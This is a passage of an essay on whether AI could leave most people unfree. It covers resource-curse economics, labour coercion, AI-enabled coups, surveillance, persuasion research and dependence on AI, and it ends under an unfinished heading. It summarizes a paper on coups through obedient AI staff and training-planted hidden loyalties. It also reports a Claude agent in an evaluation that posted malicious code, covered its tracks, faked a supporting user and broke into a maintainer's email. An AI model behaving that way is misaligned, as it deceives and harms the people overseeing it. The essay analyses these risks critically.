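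Rentier states live on income such as oil revenue instead of taxes on their people. Many countries rich in minerals have done worse by their citizens than countries with more varied economies, a pattern economists call the resource curse. The idea of an "intelligence curse" extends this to AI. Today a government that builds a school gets back a more productive taxpayer, and a company that pays well gets better staff. Once AI produces the revenue, neither investment earns a return. Unlike oil, which runs out and needs some people to extract it, AI would keep improving and could eventually run its own supply chain.

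Oil states have differed in how well they treat their people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of a little over $8,000 per person a year between 1995 and 2014, and each had had a single autocratic ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109, and most people stayed extremely poor. Eibl and Hertog argue that the countries diverged because rulers spend on welfare when they fear a revolt.

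So rulers who don't need taxes from their people may still look after those people. But Omanis received their clinics from a sultan they could not vote out, which puts them in the same row of the table as the woman with the revocable grant. Norway did better on both counts, with an oil fund worth over $300,000 per citizen and a government that answers to voters, but it had been a stable democracy for decades before it found oil. Much would depend on whether AI also freed rulers from their fear of revolt and their need for soldiers and officials.

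The argument that most people in the world could lose their freedom is strongest for poorer countries. The leading AI companies are concentrated in two countries, so if AI profits replaced wages, many poorer governments would have little to tax. Their citizens would depend on payments from foreigners who had no duty to give them a vote or a hearing, and payments that cross borders would be the easiest to stop. In early 2025, the US government cancelled more than four fifths of its aid agency's programmes within about seven weeks, and the people who had relied on clinics the agency funded had no court to appeal to.

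### Grants, jobs and shared ownership

Jobs create dependence, just as grants do. In the original bargain, the worker would have lost 35 if her employer had dismissed her. If she had already had an outside option of 60, her wage would have been 80, halfway between 60 and 100, and she would have lost only 20. Philip Pettit has defended a basic income on republican grounds for this kind of reason, since it lets people leave a bad boss. A grant can reduce domination by employers while giving the state a way to dominate people. Whether people end up freer depends on whether employers or the state have more power over them and fewer rules to obey.

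Restrepo suggests sharing the income from AI either through a universal income or by treating computing power as a public resource, like land, and distributing the returns widely. The second option sounds more like ownership, but much depends on who controls the payments.

Alaska's oil dividend shows that a government can cut people's income from a shared asset. The state invests part of its oil revenue in a public fund and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. Many Alaskans think of it as their share of the oil, but their claim to it, though politically strong, is not a property right. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the money for the dividend, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that he was entitled to do so.

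Giving people their own shares creates a different problem, because they can sell them. When Russia privatized its state companies in the early 1990s, it gave citizens vouchers they could exchange for shares. Many people needed cash and sold theirs cheaply, and a small number of buyers acquired much of the country's industry. A law could forbid people to sell their shares in AI companies, but then someone else would have to manage the shares, and would gain some of the power that ownership was supposed to spread.

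A legislature can tax or seize private property too. The difference is how many people would have to agree, and whether the owner could fight back in court. Splitting income among several sources also helps. If the woman's extra 30 came from six independent funds that paid her 5 each, no manager could take away more than 5, so each would have much less chance of buying her silence.

These arrangements show that people can depend on income from AI without being dominated. They would have to be in place while workers can still strike and governments still need workers' taxes, because people would have less bargaining power afterwards.

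### Masters need valuable workers

Slavery is an odd thing to expect from a technology that makes human work worthless. Aristotle wrote in the *Politics*, in the fourth century BC, that if shuttles could weave by themselves, master craftsmen would not need assistants and masters would not need slaves. He considered this impossible and used it to explain why slaves were necessary. AI and robots could come close to making it real, including for household service, which he regarded as a slave's proper work.

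The economist Evsey Domar developed a similar idea into a theory in *The Causes of Slavery* (1969), which treated slavery and serfdom together and began with Russia. From the late fifteenth century, Moscow needed soldiers for its wars and couldn't afford to pay them, so it gave them land. The land was worth little without peasants, who were moving away to newly conquered territory with better soil. Landowners competed for the peasants who remained. The state gradually took away the peasants' right to move, and by the middle of the seventeenth century they were serfs.

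Domar argues that a country can have any two of free land, free peasants and landowners who don't work, but never all three. Where land is plentiful, a peasant can farm for himself, so an employer has to pay him nearly everything he produces. A landowner can then live off the peasant's work only by stopping him from leaving. Where people are plentiful and land is scarce, hunger keeps wages low, and landowners can live on rent without owning anybody.

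Domar also worked out when an owner would gain by freeing his slaves. If a free worker produces 10 more than a slave, because he is better motivated, but costs 20 more in wages than a slave costs in food, the owner keeps his slaves. If population growth lowers wages until a free worker costs only 2 more than a slave, the owner gains by freeing his slaves and hiring workers instead. Domar wrote that owning people then "becomes pointless" and that "they become free provided they stay poor".

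AI would affect the labour market much as a huge increase in population would. If Domar is right, AI should make slavery less profitable and leave people free and poor. Once machines cost less than a slave's food, an owner who cared only about profit would not want slaves, even if they cost nothing to buy.

Domar acknowledged weaknesses in his theory. After the Black Death of 1348, labour in England became very scarce, yet serfdom did not return. VoxEU's *Labour scarcity and labour coercion* summarizes the usual explanation that peasants had better alternatives because they could now find vacant land elsewhere. Domar also accepted that serfdom could outlast its causes, that owners might keep slaves for prestige, and that his model could not predict the government's decisions.

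*The Economics of Labor Coercion* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2011) explains how scarce labour can either increase or reduce coercion. In its model, an employer spends money on "guns", which stand for guards, confiscated papers, friendly judges and anything else that makes it harder to refuse him. Guns worsen the worker's outside option, meaning what she can expect if she refuses, so she accepts terms she would otherwise reject. Employers use more coercion when the worker's output is worth more and less when her outside option is better. Scarce labour raises both, so it increases coercion only if the effect of the higher output value is larger. That may be why a shortage of people was followed by serfdom in eastern Europe, where grain prices were high and towns were few, and by freedom in the west.

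AI would push both of these in the other direction. It would reduce what an employer gains from human work, which discourages coercion, but it could take away people's other ways of earning a living, which encourages it. In the wage example, the gap between what the woman's work was worth and what she could live on without it was 70 before AI. When AI costs 20 and she has 30 of her own, the gap disappears, so a coercive employer has nothing to gain. If she lost her plot and savings and had only 5, the gap would be 15, which might tempt someone but wouldn't pay for many guards. Destitute people would remain at some risk, but the general incentive to enslave would be much weaker than it has been for most of history.

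The model also fits the scam compounds, where AI tools have made captives more profitable. Acemoglu and Wolitzky find that more productive employers use more coercion, so forced labour could also grow in other industries as long as employers still need people to work with AI.

This objection greatly weakens the idea that owners of AI would enslave most people for their labour. It weakens the argument about domination less, because a grantor can have power over people without wanting their work. He may want their votes or their silence, or he may keep the power without wanting anything from them. But the objection also raises the possibility that people whose work is not needed would get no grant at all. If the owners simply ignored them, they would have no master but might have nothing to eat.

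English landowners faced a version of this choice in the sixteenth century, when wool was profitable and sheep needed far fewer workers than crops. They had no use for the villagers as serfs, and many landowners evicted them. Thomas More complained that sheep were devouring men. Some of the evicted villagers became vagrants, which frightened the authorities. In 1547 Parliament turned to slavery as a way of controlling people who had no place in the economy, passing a law under which a vagrant who refused work could be branded and enslaved for two years. Hardly anyone seems to have enforced the law, and Parliament repealed it within three years.

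## Whether those who control AI could rule everyone else

The Tudor Parliament could make slavery the penalty for vagrancy, but it needed magistrates and constables to carry out the law, and few of them did. Rulers have nearly always had this difficulty. If AI could do the constables' work, a small group might rule without most people's help, and could dominate them even if it had no use for their labour. No report shows the cardinal making this argument either. It depends on four claims:

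1. Rulers have needed many soldiers, officials and workers to cooperate.
2. AI can replace that cooperation.
3. A few people can control the AI that does so.
4. No other power would stop them.

### The people a ruler depends on

La Boétie thought that a tyrant had only the power his subjects gave him, and some modern coups have failed because troops did not cooperate. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent tanks into Moscow, but the forces they were counting on did not storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed in three days. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Many soldiers held back, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours.

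A plot that needs fewer people has fewer ways to fail. Suppose, for illustration, that an illegal order needs a hundred people to carry it out, and each has a 5% chance of refusing or leaking it. The chance that all of them comply is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. With ten people, it is about 60%. Real soldiers watch one another and tend to obey or refuse together, so the true odds would differ.

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and the violent ones 26%. The nonviolent movements were usually larger, and more soldiers and officials defected to them. Chenoweth later found that only about a third of nonviolent campaigns succeeded in the 2010s, so nonviolent resistance was becoming a weaker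 check on rulers before AI agents existed.

People's ability to bring down their rulers was never a very strong check on power. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research group that rates governments, estimated that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2024. If living under unchecked power makes a person unfree, then most people are already unfree without AI. But the cardinal spoke of a new civilization. Autocracies so far have not been permanent, and AI might make possible one that its own people could no longer bring down.

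### Replacing officials and soldiers

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways AI could help a person or small group seize power. First, an institution could replace its staff with AI systems that obey only its leader, whereas human officers swear an oath to a constitution and can refuse orders. Second, someone with access to a system's training could give it a hidden loyalty, which would remain in every ministry or army that used it. Third, a few people could keep for themselves a system far better than anyone else's at planning, weapons design and hacking, which would give them the equivalent of a huge secret staff of experts. Davidson discussed the paper at length in Filan's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

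The 5% chance of refusal means something different for AI, because a thousand copies of one model would probably all obey an illegal order or all refuse it. This means a well-trained model could be a better safeguard than a human army. Davidson and his co-authors therefore want developers to train AI to refuse to help with coups, to let outsiders check systems for hidden loyalties, and to make sure that nobody has sole access to the strongest models.

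AI can already do much of an official's paperwork, but it can't yet replace a riot squad. General-purpose models control robots unreliably, and someone still has to arrest people, guard them and repair the drones. For now, a ruler who relied on AI would probably need far fewer clerks and informers, but nearly as many armed men. Weapons that choose their own targets could change this by letting a government do without soldiers who might refuse to fire on a crowd. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, said in a February 2026 interview that democracies might one day need such weapons to defend themselves if their enemies used them first.

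### Surveillance

Spying on a whole population used to take many people. In 1989, East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees and perhaps 180,000 informants in a country of 16 million, or about one person in sixty. Suppose each East German had produced 10,000 words of messages and phone calls a day. That is about 13,000 tokens, the word fragments AI companies use to set their prices. At ten cents per million tokens, a plausible price for a small AI model in 2025, having the model read everything would have cost about 50 cents per person a year, or $8 million for the whole country.

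An AI could read everything more easily than it could identify who was a threat. Suppose one person in 10,000 were plotting against the government in a country of 16 million, and the AI judged 99% of people correctly. It would catch nearly all of the 1,600 plotters but also accuse about 160,000 innocent people. That would make it useless to a democracy that cared about justice, though a ruler who mainly wanted people to be afraid might not mind.

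The best evidence that surveillance AI helps autocrats comes from an older technology, facial recognition. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman matched thousands of episodes of unrest in China with records of government purchases, and found that local governments bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area. To test whether the technology reduced unrest, they used the weather, since people protest more on fine days. Where officials had already bought a lot of it, fine weather led to less unrest than it did elsewhere. The firms that won these contracts went on to produce more software, including for commercial customers, so repression and innovation reinforced each other.

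*Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, a later paper by the same economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to buy such technology from China, especially in years of unrest at home. It found no such pattern in AI exports from the United States. These studies concern cameras that recognize faces and police who act on the results. They show that AI can make protest rarer, but they don't show that a government could do without its police. They also predate systems that can read and summarize a whole population's conversations, so they may well understate what a government could do now.

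### Open and covert persuasion

A ruler would need fewer guards if AI could talk people into obeying. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In most of them, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in writing with an AI system or a human, and rated it again. Compared with a neutral chat, AI moved opinions by about 13 points. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them by 8.3, although they had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win £1,000. None of the 275 amateurs and debaters did better than AI's average. AI also beat professional fundraisers at winning donations to Save the Children. Each person could give any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a neutral chat, AI increased the average gift by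 about 21 pence and the fundraisers by about 7 pence.

Speed explains much of this. AI replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When the researchers made the AI write as slowly and briefly as a person, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9.

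Those experiments put people directly into political conversations, whereas *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion while people used a chatbot for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot, gave 3,160 American voters four weeks to get used to it, and then divided them at random. For eight weeks, some participants used a version that quietly argued against their view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an ordinary version, and some of these then had one conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds. The eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinion on a hypothetical ballot question by about 1 percentage point, too little to distinguish from chance, while the single open conversation moved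 it by 21 points.

Covert persuasion failed partly because the chatbot had few chances to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of participants never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. When the subject did come up, the chatbot wrote a median of 54 words about it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. At that rate, an average participant read perhaps 100 to 160 words about basic income in two months, less than in one open chat. If AI persuades by supplying a lot of information, as Hackenburg and colleagues found, it can't persuade through brief asides. Longer or more frequent asides would reveal the attempt to persuade, and even the restrained version led some users to think that the chatbot was biased and to recommend it less.

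Timing exaggerated the gap between the open and covert effects, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, while some participants had last seen a covert argument weeks before. The covert effect was larger among participants whose chatbot had an opportunity to make the argument in the last day. For those in this group who received the argument, it was roughly two fifths of the open effect. This comparison is rough because the researchers made it after seeing the data and the participants had chosen what to talk about.

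This is fairly reassuring about companies that have competitors, but less so about a government that controls every chatbot its citizens can use, since it doesn't need to hide anything or worry about losing customers. People in the open conversation could tell that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and it persuaded them anyway. A ruler could make such conversations part of school or a condition of receiving benefits. Hackenburg and colleagues studied volunteers, so their results don't show whether compulsory lessons would also change people's minds.

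AI persuasion on a national scale has yet to appear. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), a review of the research, found no evidence that the laboratory results had carried over to the real world. Developers can also restrain their systems. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026), AI argued for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans and could both strengthen and weaken belief. But telling a model to be accurate made it much worse at promoting conspiracies, and one leading model almost always refused to try. Such restraints protect the public only as long as the developer wants them to. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, power could flow to the companies that decide what it will argue for.

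### Who controls the leading systems

Very few people have the final say over the strongest models, as Anthropic's plan to sell shares to the public shows. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (October 2026), a trust elects most of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold stock in the company. The seven co-founders hold, through a holding company, a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything else. They lose this power once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. Public shareholders have almost no control. At Meta, which also builds AI, Mark Zuckerberg alone holds a majority of the votes.

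Dividing power over Anthropic between a trust and seven founders is a modest safeguard, since no one person can decide everything and investors can't force the company to put profit first. Votes decide who runs a company, but those leaders have always needed employees, who could object, resign or call a journalist. That protection is weakening as AI does more of the employees' work. Anthropic said that its AI system, Claude, was already writing over 90% of the company's code in September, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026).

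Governments have more power over AI companies than the companies have over governments. A state can license AI, buy it, restrict exports of the chips it needs or close a data centre. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 allows the president to make companies put defence orders first, and the Chinese authorities face fewer legal obstacles to putting pressure on a firm. A head of government who wanted to seize power would also already have an army, a police force and some claim to people's obedience. So a president or party leader seems more likely than a chief executive to use AI to rule everyone else, unless the executive had a large technical lead that the government hadn't noticed.

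Open-weight models work against this concentration of power. Their developers publish the billions of numbers that make up the trained system, so anyone with enough computers can run it without permission. The best ones are Chinese and some months behind the leading private models. This delay matters more the faster AI improves. A system six months behind would be about 16% weaker than the leader if the relevant ability doubled every two years, but 75% weaker if it doubled every three months. A group with open-weight AI but few computers would also struggle against a government with millions of chips.

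Theft could spread the technology too. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher on the board of the foundation that controls OpenAI, said in November 2026 that "extremely unsophisticated actors" had recently got far enough into the systems of OpenAI and Anthropic to copy most of their work on algorithms (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). Weak security makes it harder for one group to keep the best AI to itself, but the thief may be another government with the same ambitions.

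### What could stop them

Competition is the check on AI companies that customers see most, because they can stop using a chatbot they distrust. It does little for people whose government chooses the system that reads their tax returns. Competition also pushes companies to hand more work to AI before they know whether it is safe.

Courts and elections were still working in late 2026, at least in the United States. In November, California sued OpenAI over a cyberattack by the company's AI agents, alleging that it had built AI without adequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). In that month's elections, campaign groups funded by the AI industry did poorly, while groups that favoured safety rules did well (Transformer, *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, 2026). This suggests that AI companies did not yet control American politics.

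Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes laws that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to outlaw superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Amodei's measures might expose a secret project or a hidden loyalty, but they would also give more power to the government, which is the most likely source of a coup. It would help to add rules about whom government AI obeys and to let the courts and the legislature each inspect it.

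Checks on power need people to carry them out. A judge who orders a prisoner's release relies on a guard to open the door. If an AI system controlled the door and obeyed only the president, the judge's order would still be lawful, but she could not enforce it. A country that replaces its officials with AI could therefore lose its checks without repealing any law, so it would be wise to decide whom the systems obey before dismissing the officials.

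Other countries are the largest obstacle to ruling most people in the world. Anyone who seized power in both the United States and China would govern about a fifth of humanity. To control a majority, they would have to subdue or buy off many other states, several of which have nuclear weapons. A big enough lead in AI might make that possible, although nobody has shown how. It seems more likely that existing autocracies will use AI to become harder to remove, and that some weak democracies will become autocracies too. Most people could then live under domination without any one person or group ruling the world.

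### Rule by AI systems themselves

All of this assumes that the AI obeys, and Christiano is more worried that it won't. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) reports that he began a series of lectures in Toronto in November 2026 by warning of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years". He meant AI systems that pursue their own goals and "call the shots", so that even a president who wanted to stop them couldn't. If development continues as fast as possible, he thinks the odds of this within three years are roughly even. He put the risk for the coming year nearer 10% than 1%. In an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), he also said that without a slowdown there is a 1 in 3 chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI's foundation.

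His reason is that training rewards an AI system for getting a high score, not for wanting what people want. He gave the example of a Claude agent that had posted malicious code during a safety evaluation. According to Field (2026), in *‘Sock puppets’*, the agent then covered its tracks, invented a second user to vouch for it and broke into the email of the person who maintained the software. This shows that an AI system will sometimes deceive people who get in its way, even when nobody has told it to, but not that such a system could take over a country. Christiano's percentages are his informed judgement and can't be derived from the evidence. But he knows the technology as well as almost anyone, and developers have not found a reliable way to rule out the danger.

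A takeover of this kind would not be misuse, because nobody would have chosen it. Slavery is also a poor description of it, since a machine that can do everything better would have little use for human workers. Christiano expects that many people might die and that survivors would lose the power to govern themselves. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, has long compared humanity's future to that of "pet Labradors", as Mills reported. A well-fed pet resembles the slave with a kindly master in the republican example, but the word "slave" adds little if people might only be obstacles.

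Even so, the two dangers are connected. Someone who staged a coup with AI would have to trust it with weapons and secrets. They would also have driven out the people who could have noticed if it was disloyal, so they might be the last to find out. Outsiders might be unable to tell who was in charge. *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026) reports Christiano's warning that a person on the street would not know whether a crisis came from AI itself or from a government or company abusing it.

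### The dispute over handing over decisions

People could also hand power to AI without a coup. In November 2026, the leaders of the AI companies argued in public over whether people should do so. Mills, of the news site Axios, reported that some Anthropic employees thought humanity would, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She cited Amodei's remarks about turning "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI, and an essay in which he imagined AI distributing resources in a future economy. She also reported that he had named many cases in which people should stay in charge, even if they made worse decisions. An Anthropic spokesperson told her that he had often advocated human control, and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

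Two of Anthropic's competitors took the opposite side, without naming the company. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's work on AI, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future".

Castro (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Amodei replied the same day, calling it "absurd" to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. Amodei wrote that AI should stay subject to "legitimate democratic processes" and that society should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He accused Axios of confusing letting AI govern society with letting it complete a task such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of using slogans about human control while building the same products. Constantin (2026) reported in *Amodei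 says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's head of AI, agreed with him. Axios stood by its story, and The Straits Times noted that Amodei had not addressed his earlier remarks.

In public, then, all of them reject rule by AI. Amodei's distinction is real, but it blurs when the tasks belong to a government. An AI system that handles one asylum claim from start to finish has completed a task, but if it handles all of them, it may in effect be setting asylum policy. The republican test is whether people can overrule the system and take the work back. A parliament that can do both keeps its power when it delegates the work. If it has dismissed every official who understood the cases, it has probably lost that power, even if it still has the legal authority and nobody has misused the AI.

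### Floridi, Dignum and the cardinal

Some respected scholars think talk of an AI apocalypse is nonsense. Luciano Floridi, a philosopher who directs Yale's Digital Ethics Center, called it the sum of disinformation, propaganda, interests and greed in an interview (Garcia, *A teoria do apocalipse da IA é a soma de desinformação, propaganda*, 2026). He doesn't think AI is trivial, though. He sees it as agency without intelligence, because it acts and has effects but understands nothing (Fontevecchia, *Luciano Floridi*, 2026). He would rather people adopted it critically than tried to halt it.

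Virginia Dignum, a Portuguese-Dutch professor at Umeå University in Sweden, has advised the United Nations and the European Commission on AI. In Alexandre's *Não há evidência científica de que a IA vá exterminar a humanidade* (2026), an interview for a Portuguese newspaper, she said there is no scientific evidence that AI will exterminate humanity. She thinks the danger comes from the companies that promote the story of machines developing a will of their own. That story can make a product sound powerful and distract from what its makers are doing.

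Floridi's and Dignum's objections count against Christiano more than against the cardinal. Floridi may be right that AI understands nothing, but the Claude agent didn't need understanding in his sense to deceive a maintainer. Christiano's argument requires machines to pursue goals effectively, not to be conscious. Dignum is right that nobody has proved AI will exterminate humanity, but the same is true of any disaster that hasn't happened yet.

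The cardinal warned about people misusing AI, and Floridi and Dignum come close to agreeing with him on this. In the headline of Italpress' *IA, Floridi “Le paure vere sono chi controlla cosa, i dati* (2026), Floridi's list of real fears begins with who controls what. *El filósofo que asesora a la ONU sobre la IA* (del Castillo, 2026) reports that another philosopher, who sits on a United Nations panel of 40 experts, argued that people need to regain control from the "tech bros" rather than from AI, and that the vast majority will lose out unless they act now. This is close to the cardinal's warning about "most people", though losing out is milder than slavery. A dictator could also do a great deal with a system that has agency but lacks intelligence, since it would carry out orders without checking whether they were lawful.

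Dignum's suspicion applies to the cardinal's warning in one respect. A prediction that AI could enslave most of humanity makes the companies that sell it look powerful, even if the person making the prediction dislikes them. Those companies can then present themselves as the only people competent to prevent that outcome.

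## Whether relying on AI for judgement is a form of servitude

People could also lose their freedom without a coup or a cancelled payment, by asking AI what to do until they could no longer decide for themselves. This is close to the cardinal's lectures on algorithms and forgotten stories, though no report shows him making the argument. It has four premises:

1. People hand their judgements to AI.
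2. Their own ability to judge then weakens.
3. The system's design or its owner steers them.
4. This is servitude even though they chose it.

### Kant and the Grand Inquisitor

In his 1784 essay "What Is Enlightenment?", Immanuel Kant defined enlightenment as leaving self-imposed immaturity, the inability to use one's own understanding without another person's guidance. It is self-imposed when people have the understanding but lack the courage to use it. Kant wrote that with a book to understand for him, a pastor to be his conscience and a doctor to choose his diet, "I need not think, if I can only pay". People can now use a chatbot for all three purposes, often for free.

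Kant also explained how people who choose to rely on others' judgement become unable to use their own. In his account, guardians warn people that thinking for themselves is dangerous. The danger is small, since anyone would learn after a few mistakes, but someone who has never tried grows fond of his immaturity and for a time really can't think for himself. Kant thought few people would escape this alone, though a public that was free to argue in print probably would.

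In Dostoevsky's *The Brothers Karamazov* (1880), Ivan Karamazov tells a story in which Christ returns to Seville during the Inquisition, and an old cardinal, the Grand Inquisitor, arrests him. The Inquisitor says that freedom torments people, and that they will eventually surrender it to their rulers and beg, "Make us your slaves, but feed us." Billions will then live like happy children, he predicts, while a hundred thousand rulers bear the burden of knowing good from evil. This closely resembles a civilization in which most people are slaves, although nothing shows that Tolentino de Mendonça had the story in mind. Hunt's *Inteligência artificial, Dostoiévski e o medo muito humano da liberdade* (2026) connects Dostoevsky with AI and the fear of freedom.

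Kant's readers could recover with some courage, but the Inquisitor's subjects would give their freedom away again because they want to be rid of it. Dostoevsky gave this speech to a character he opposed, so it is a challenge to believers in freedom rather than his own view of people.

### Losing a skill, becoming dependent and being controlled

The man who asks a chatbot what to eat, whom to date and how to vote might lose a skill, such as planning a week's meals. He might keep the skill but become dependent on the chatbot, and panic whenever the service is down. Or the company that runs it might control him, by taking money from a restaurant chain to recommend its food. Only control involves a master, and any of the three can happen without the others.

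Losing a skill can be harmless. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. In their view, losing a skill disempowers people only if they needed it to see the world accurately or to judge and act by their own values. Someone who can no longer tell good advice from bad has lost a skill of that kind, and would also find it harder to notice that another person was controlling them.

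### How readily people accept AI's answers

*Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments in which 1,372 people were given reasoning problems that tempt people into a quick wrong answer. Participants could consult a chatbot, which the researchers had secretly set to be right on some problems and wrong on others. They consulted it more than half the time. In the first experiment, compared with working without AI, their accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the chatbot was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using it also made them more confident, even after errors.

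Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem. Paying people for correct answers and telling them how they had done did not eliminate it, which gives the Inquisitor's argument some support. But trusting a source that is often right can be sensible, and the experiments did not test whether people reasoned worse afterwards.

People also become less willing to admit ignorance when they have AI advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports this effect even when the advice was wrong and people were paid for accuracy. The researchers chose questions that the AI nearly always got wrong, so the effect of mostly reliable advice remains unknown.

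Real conversations look less alarming. Sharma and colleagues, some of whom work at Anthropic, used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. Severe cases of each kind appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Milder cases were more common. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for harm, compared with under 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of use.

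In the worst cases, some users had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before replying. Others called it "Master" and asked permission for everyday decisions, although some of this was role-play.

These are shares of conversations, not people. Someone who talks to Claude three times a day has more than a thousand conversations a year, so a rate of one in a thousand could mean that many users occasionally have bad conversations or that a few have them constantly. Either way, in most recorded conversations, users were far from giving up their judgement altogether.

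### What happens to people's skills

The best-known classroom experiment took place at a Turkish high school in autumn 2023. In *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues randomly assigned the classes of nearly a thousand students to practise mathematics in one of three ways. Some students had only their books and notes, some also had GPT Base, which worked much like ChatGPT, and the rest also had GPT Tutor, which had the teachers' solutions and instructions to give hints without revealing the answer. All the students then took an exam without help.

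GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and GPT Tutor by 127%. On the exam, the GPT Base students scored 17% lower than students who had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor students scored about the same as that group. The 17% drop was only about 5 points out of 100, because the average without AI was 32. GPT Base gave the right answer only about half the time, but the researchers concluded that students did worse mainly because they used it as a crutch. The students did not realize that they had learned less.

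Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, found a similar effect in adults after 10 to 15 minutes of using AI. Their second experiment had a final sample of 585 people. Some could use GPT-5 for 11 fraction problems before the researchers removed it without warning. They got 71% of the last three problems right, compared with 77% for people who had never had it. The drop was concentrated among those who had mostly asked for answers, who got 65% right, while those who had asked for hints got 76%. People chose how to use the AI, so this comparison can't prove that asking for answers caused the difference. Participants also earned nothing for correct answers, so some may have lost patience rather than ability.

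*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer record, from the online mathematics platform ALEKS. It compares word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with interactive graph problems, which they can't. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, the time college students spent learning to solve word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In a separate set of placement tests, supervised students' response times showed no such fall.

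The researchers then examined 6,698 answers to randomly assigned questions in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer on word problems had fallen by 25% relative to graph problems. A student who once had a 60% chance of answering correctly would now have about a 53% chance. The true drop in the odds could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%, and the researchers could not see who had used AI. Still, unsupervised students became much more likely to answer word problems correctly over the same period, which is hard to explain without AI.

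Evidence about the brain is weaker. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with a chatbot, a search engine or no tools while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. Over three sessions, the chatbot users had the weakest connectivity (a measure of how activity in different parts of the brain is linked) and struggled to quote their own essays. Eighteen people returned for a fourth session, in which those who had used the chatbot wrote without tools and still showed reduced connectivity.

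Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in a comment on that paper, calculated that the experiment needed about 159 participants. They also noted that lower connectivity needn't mean less thinking, and that people who used a search engine could quote their essays as well as people who used no tools. A small pilot with high-school students, *An exploratory behavioral and electroencephalographic study of artificial intelligence-assisted learning modes* (2026), found no significant differences in brain activity between ways of using AI, though it could have missed subtle ones. None of this research establishes that using AI does lasting damage to the brain.

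Experts can lose skills they already have. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians became worse at detecting tumours unaided within three months of getting AI support, but describes research on AI and critical thinking as still at an early stage.

So unrestricted AI can reduce what people learn, and perhaps what experienced people can do. But working with fractions and detecting tumours are very different from deciding whom to marry or which government to support, and none of these studies tested whether people had become worse at such decisions. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), a study of students, raises the possibility of a cycle in which delegating work weakens the abilities people need to notice that they are delegating too much. The cycle resembles Kant's account of a minority that people grow fond of, but it is still a hypothesis.

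### Dependence on chatbots

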